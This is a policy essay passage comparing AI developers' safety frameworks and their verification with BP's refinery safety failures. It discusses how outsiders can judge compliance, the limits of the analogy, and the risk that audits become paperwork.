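Safety rules have to change as technology does, so counting revisions is a poor way to judge a developer. It is more useful to ask for the equivalent of a management of change review, which would state what risk the old rule controlled, what will control it now, and who could have refused the change. Timing also matters, because a company that relaxes a rule just before it would apply has not broken the rule, but the rule never protected anyone. Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard, described above, is open to this criticism even though the company announced the change.

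An outsider can find most revisions by comparing published versions. Departures usually come to light only through a disclosure, an employee or an inspection.

### How far the comparison with refineries holds

Refinery engineers had a mature science to draw on. They understood what happens when a tower overfills, and British regulators had published the lessons of the overfilling at Milford Haven. AI developers are still working out how to measure dangerous abilities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that other industries can derive their safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI lacks. An outsider judging whether an AI framework is adequate therefore has much less to compare it with. Compliance is easier to judge, because staff either ran a promised test or didn't, even if nobody is sure how good the test is.

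Kroll and colleagues think that people exaggerate the novelty of AI, and that the organizations around it can fail in familiar ways. One of their examples closely resembles BP's reliance on injury rates. A model for allocating medical care used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs. But Kroll and colleagues also reject the focus on hypothetical future systems, which are a large part of what AI safety frameworks address. Their evidence supports comparing AI with BP on organizational failures, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can foresee what a more capable model will do.

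AI frameworks are also young. GHSER was eight years old when the Texas City refinery exploded, while METR dates the first AI framework to September 2023. It would be unfair to call a framework a paper safety system just because its rollout is unfinished. But Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so if a framework took two years to reach every team, as OMS did at BP, a developer could release six major models before the rollout was complete.

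Some rules have no compliance record to examine because no model has reached the threshold that triggers them. An outsider can still ask for a rehearsal, in which staff act as though a model had crossed the threshold and time how long the extra safeguards take to work. The developer's record on thresholds its models have already crossed is also relevant, although a company may find it easier to add a filter than to stop a profitable release.

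Software should make checking easier. Computers can log each test automatically, and a reviewer can rerun a test on a saved copy of a model, whereas nobody could safely repeat the Texas City startup of March 23. But the refinery also had good computer records of its startups, and managers did not review them before the explosion. AI developers control their own logs and can delete them, leave them unread or fail to record something important. An outsider should ask how long the company keeps its logs and who is alerted when records are missing.

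### Is BP a fair example, and would more checks help?

The BP cases are famous because the safeguards failed, so the hindsight problem discussed earlier applies to the seven questions too. Well-run companies might do as badly on them as BP.

Asking who hears bad news would have separated some of BP's five U.S. refineries from others that shared the same policies. In 2006 the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found an open and trusting relationship between managers and workers at Cherry Point and, in general, at Carson, California, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Other questions might not have separated them, since the panel found that all five tolerated serious departures from safe practice. Toledo had a fatal fire 16 years later, but one accident is not enough to show that the distinction predicted anything.

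The panel did not believe that these weaknesses were confined to BP, but it made no findings about other companies. The BP cases are therefore useful for choosing what to ask AI developers, but they are a poor guide to how much weight each answer deserves. To determine those weights, someone would have to ask many developers the same questions, including developers with good safety records, before knowing which of them would have a serious accident.

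The other objection is that more checks will produce more paperwork. Kroll and colleagues include some audits and documentation of AI models among the "risk-reduction rituals" that nobody has shown to work. After the Macondo blowout, the US government required offshore drilling companies to have safety and environmental management programs. Almost five years after the blowout, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the regulator's audit findings suggested that some companies were using these programs to document compliance rather than manage risk.

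*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that better documentation of risk management can make AI development both safer and cheaper. That may be true of records that engineers use in their work, but it is less plausible for a questionnaire. Managers at Texas City could have answered "yes" if asked whether they analyzed hazards, monitored operating limits and tracked action items.

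Some proposed reviews of AI frameworks have the same weakness. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a reviewer looks only at documents such as published policies and organization charts, and the company announces that a review took place. This takes little staff time, but it would have missed nearly everything that went wrong at BP. Their most comprehensive version adds internal reports, interviews and technical data, but it takes much more staff time and increases the risk of leaks.

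A reviewer can limit the extra work by asking for records that staff should already have and dropping checks that never affect a decision. Gomez and colleagues also suggest auditing different parts of a company at different intervals. Checks on a model's abilities go out of date quickly, while the rules on who may stop a release change less often. For the biological weapons test, a reviewer could start with the raw results for one randomly chosen model, the name of the person who read them, and any action items still open at the model's release.
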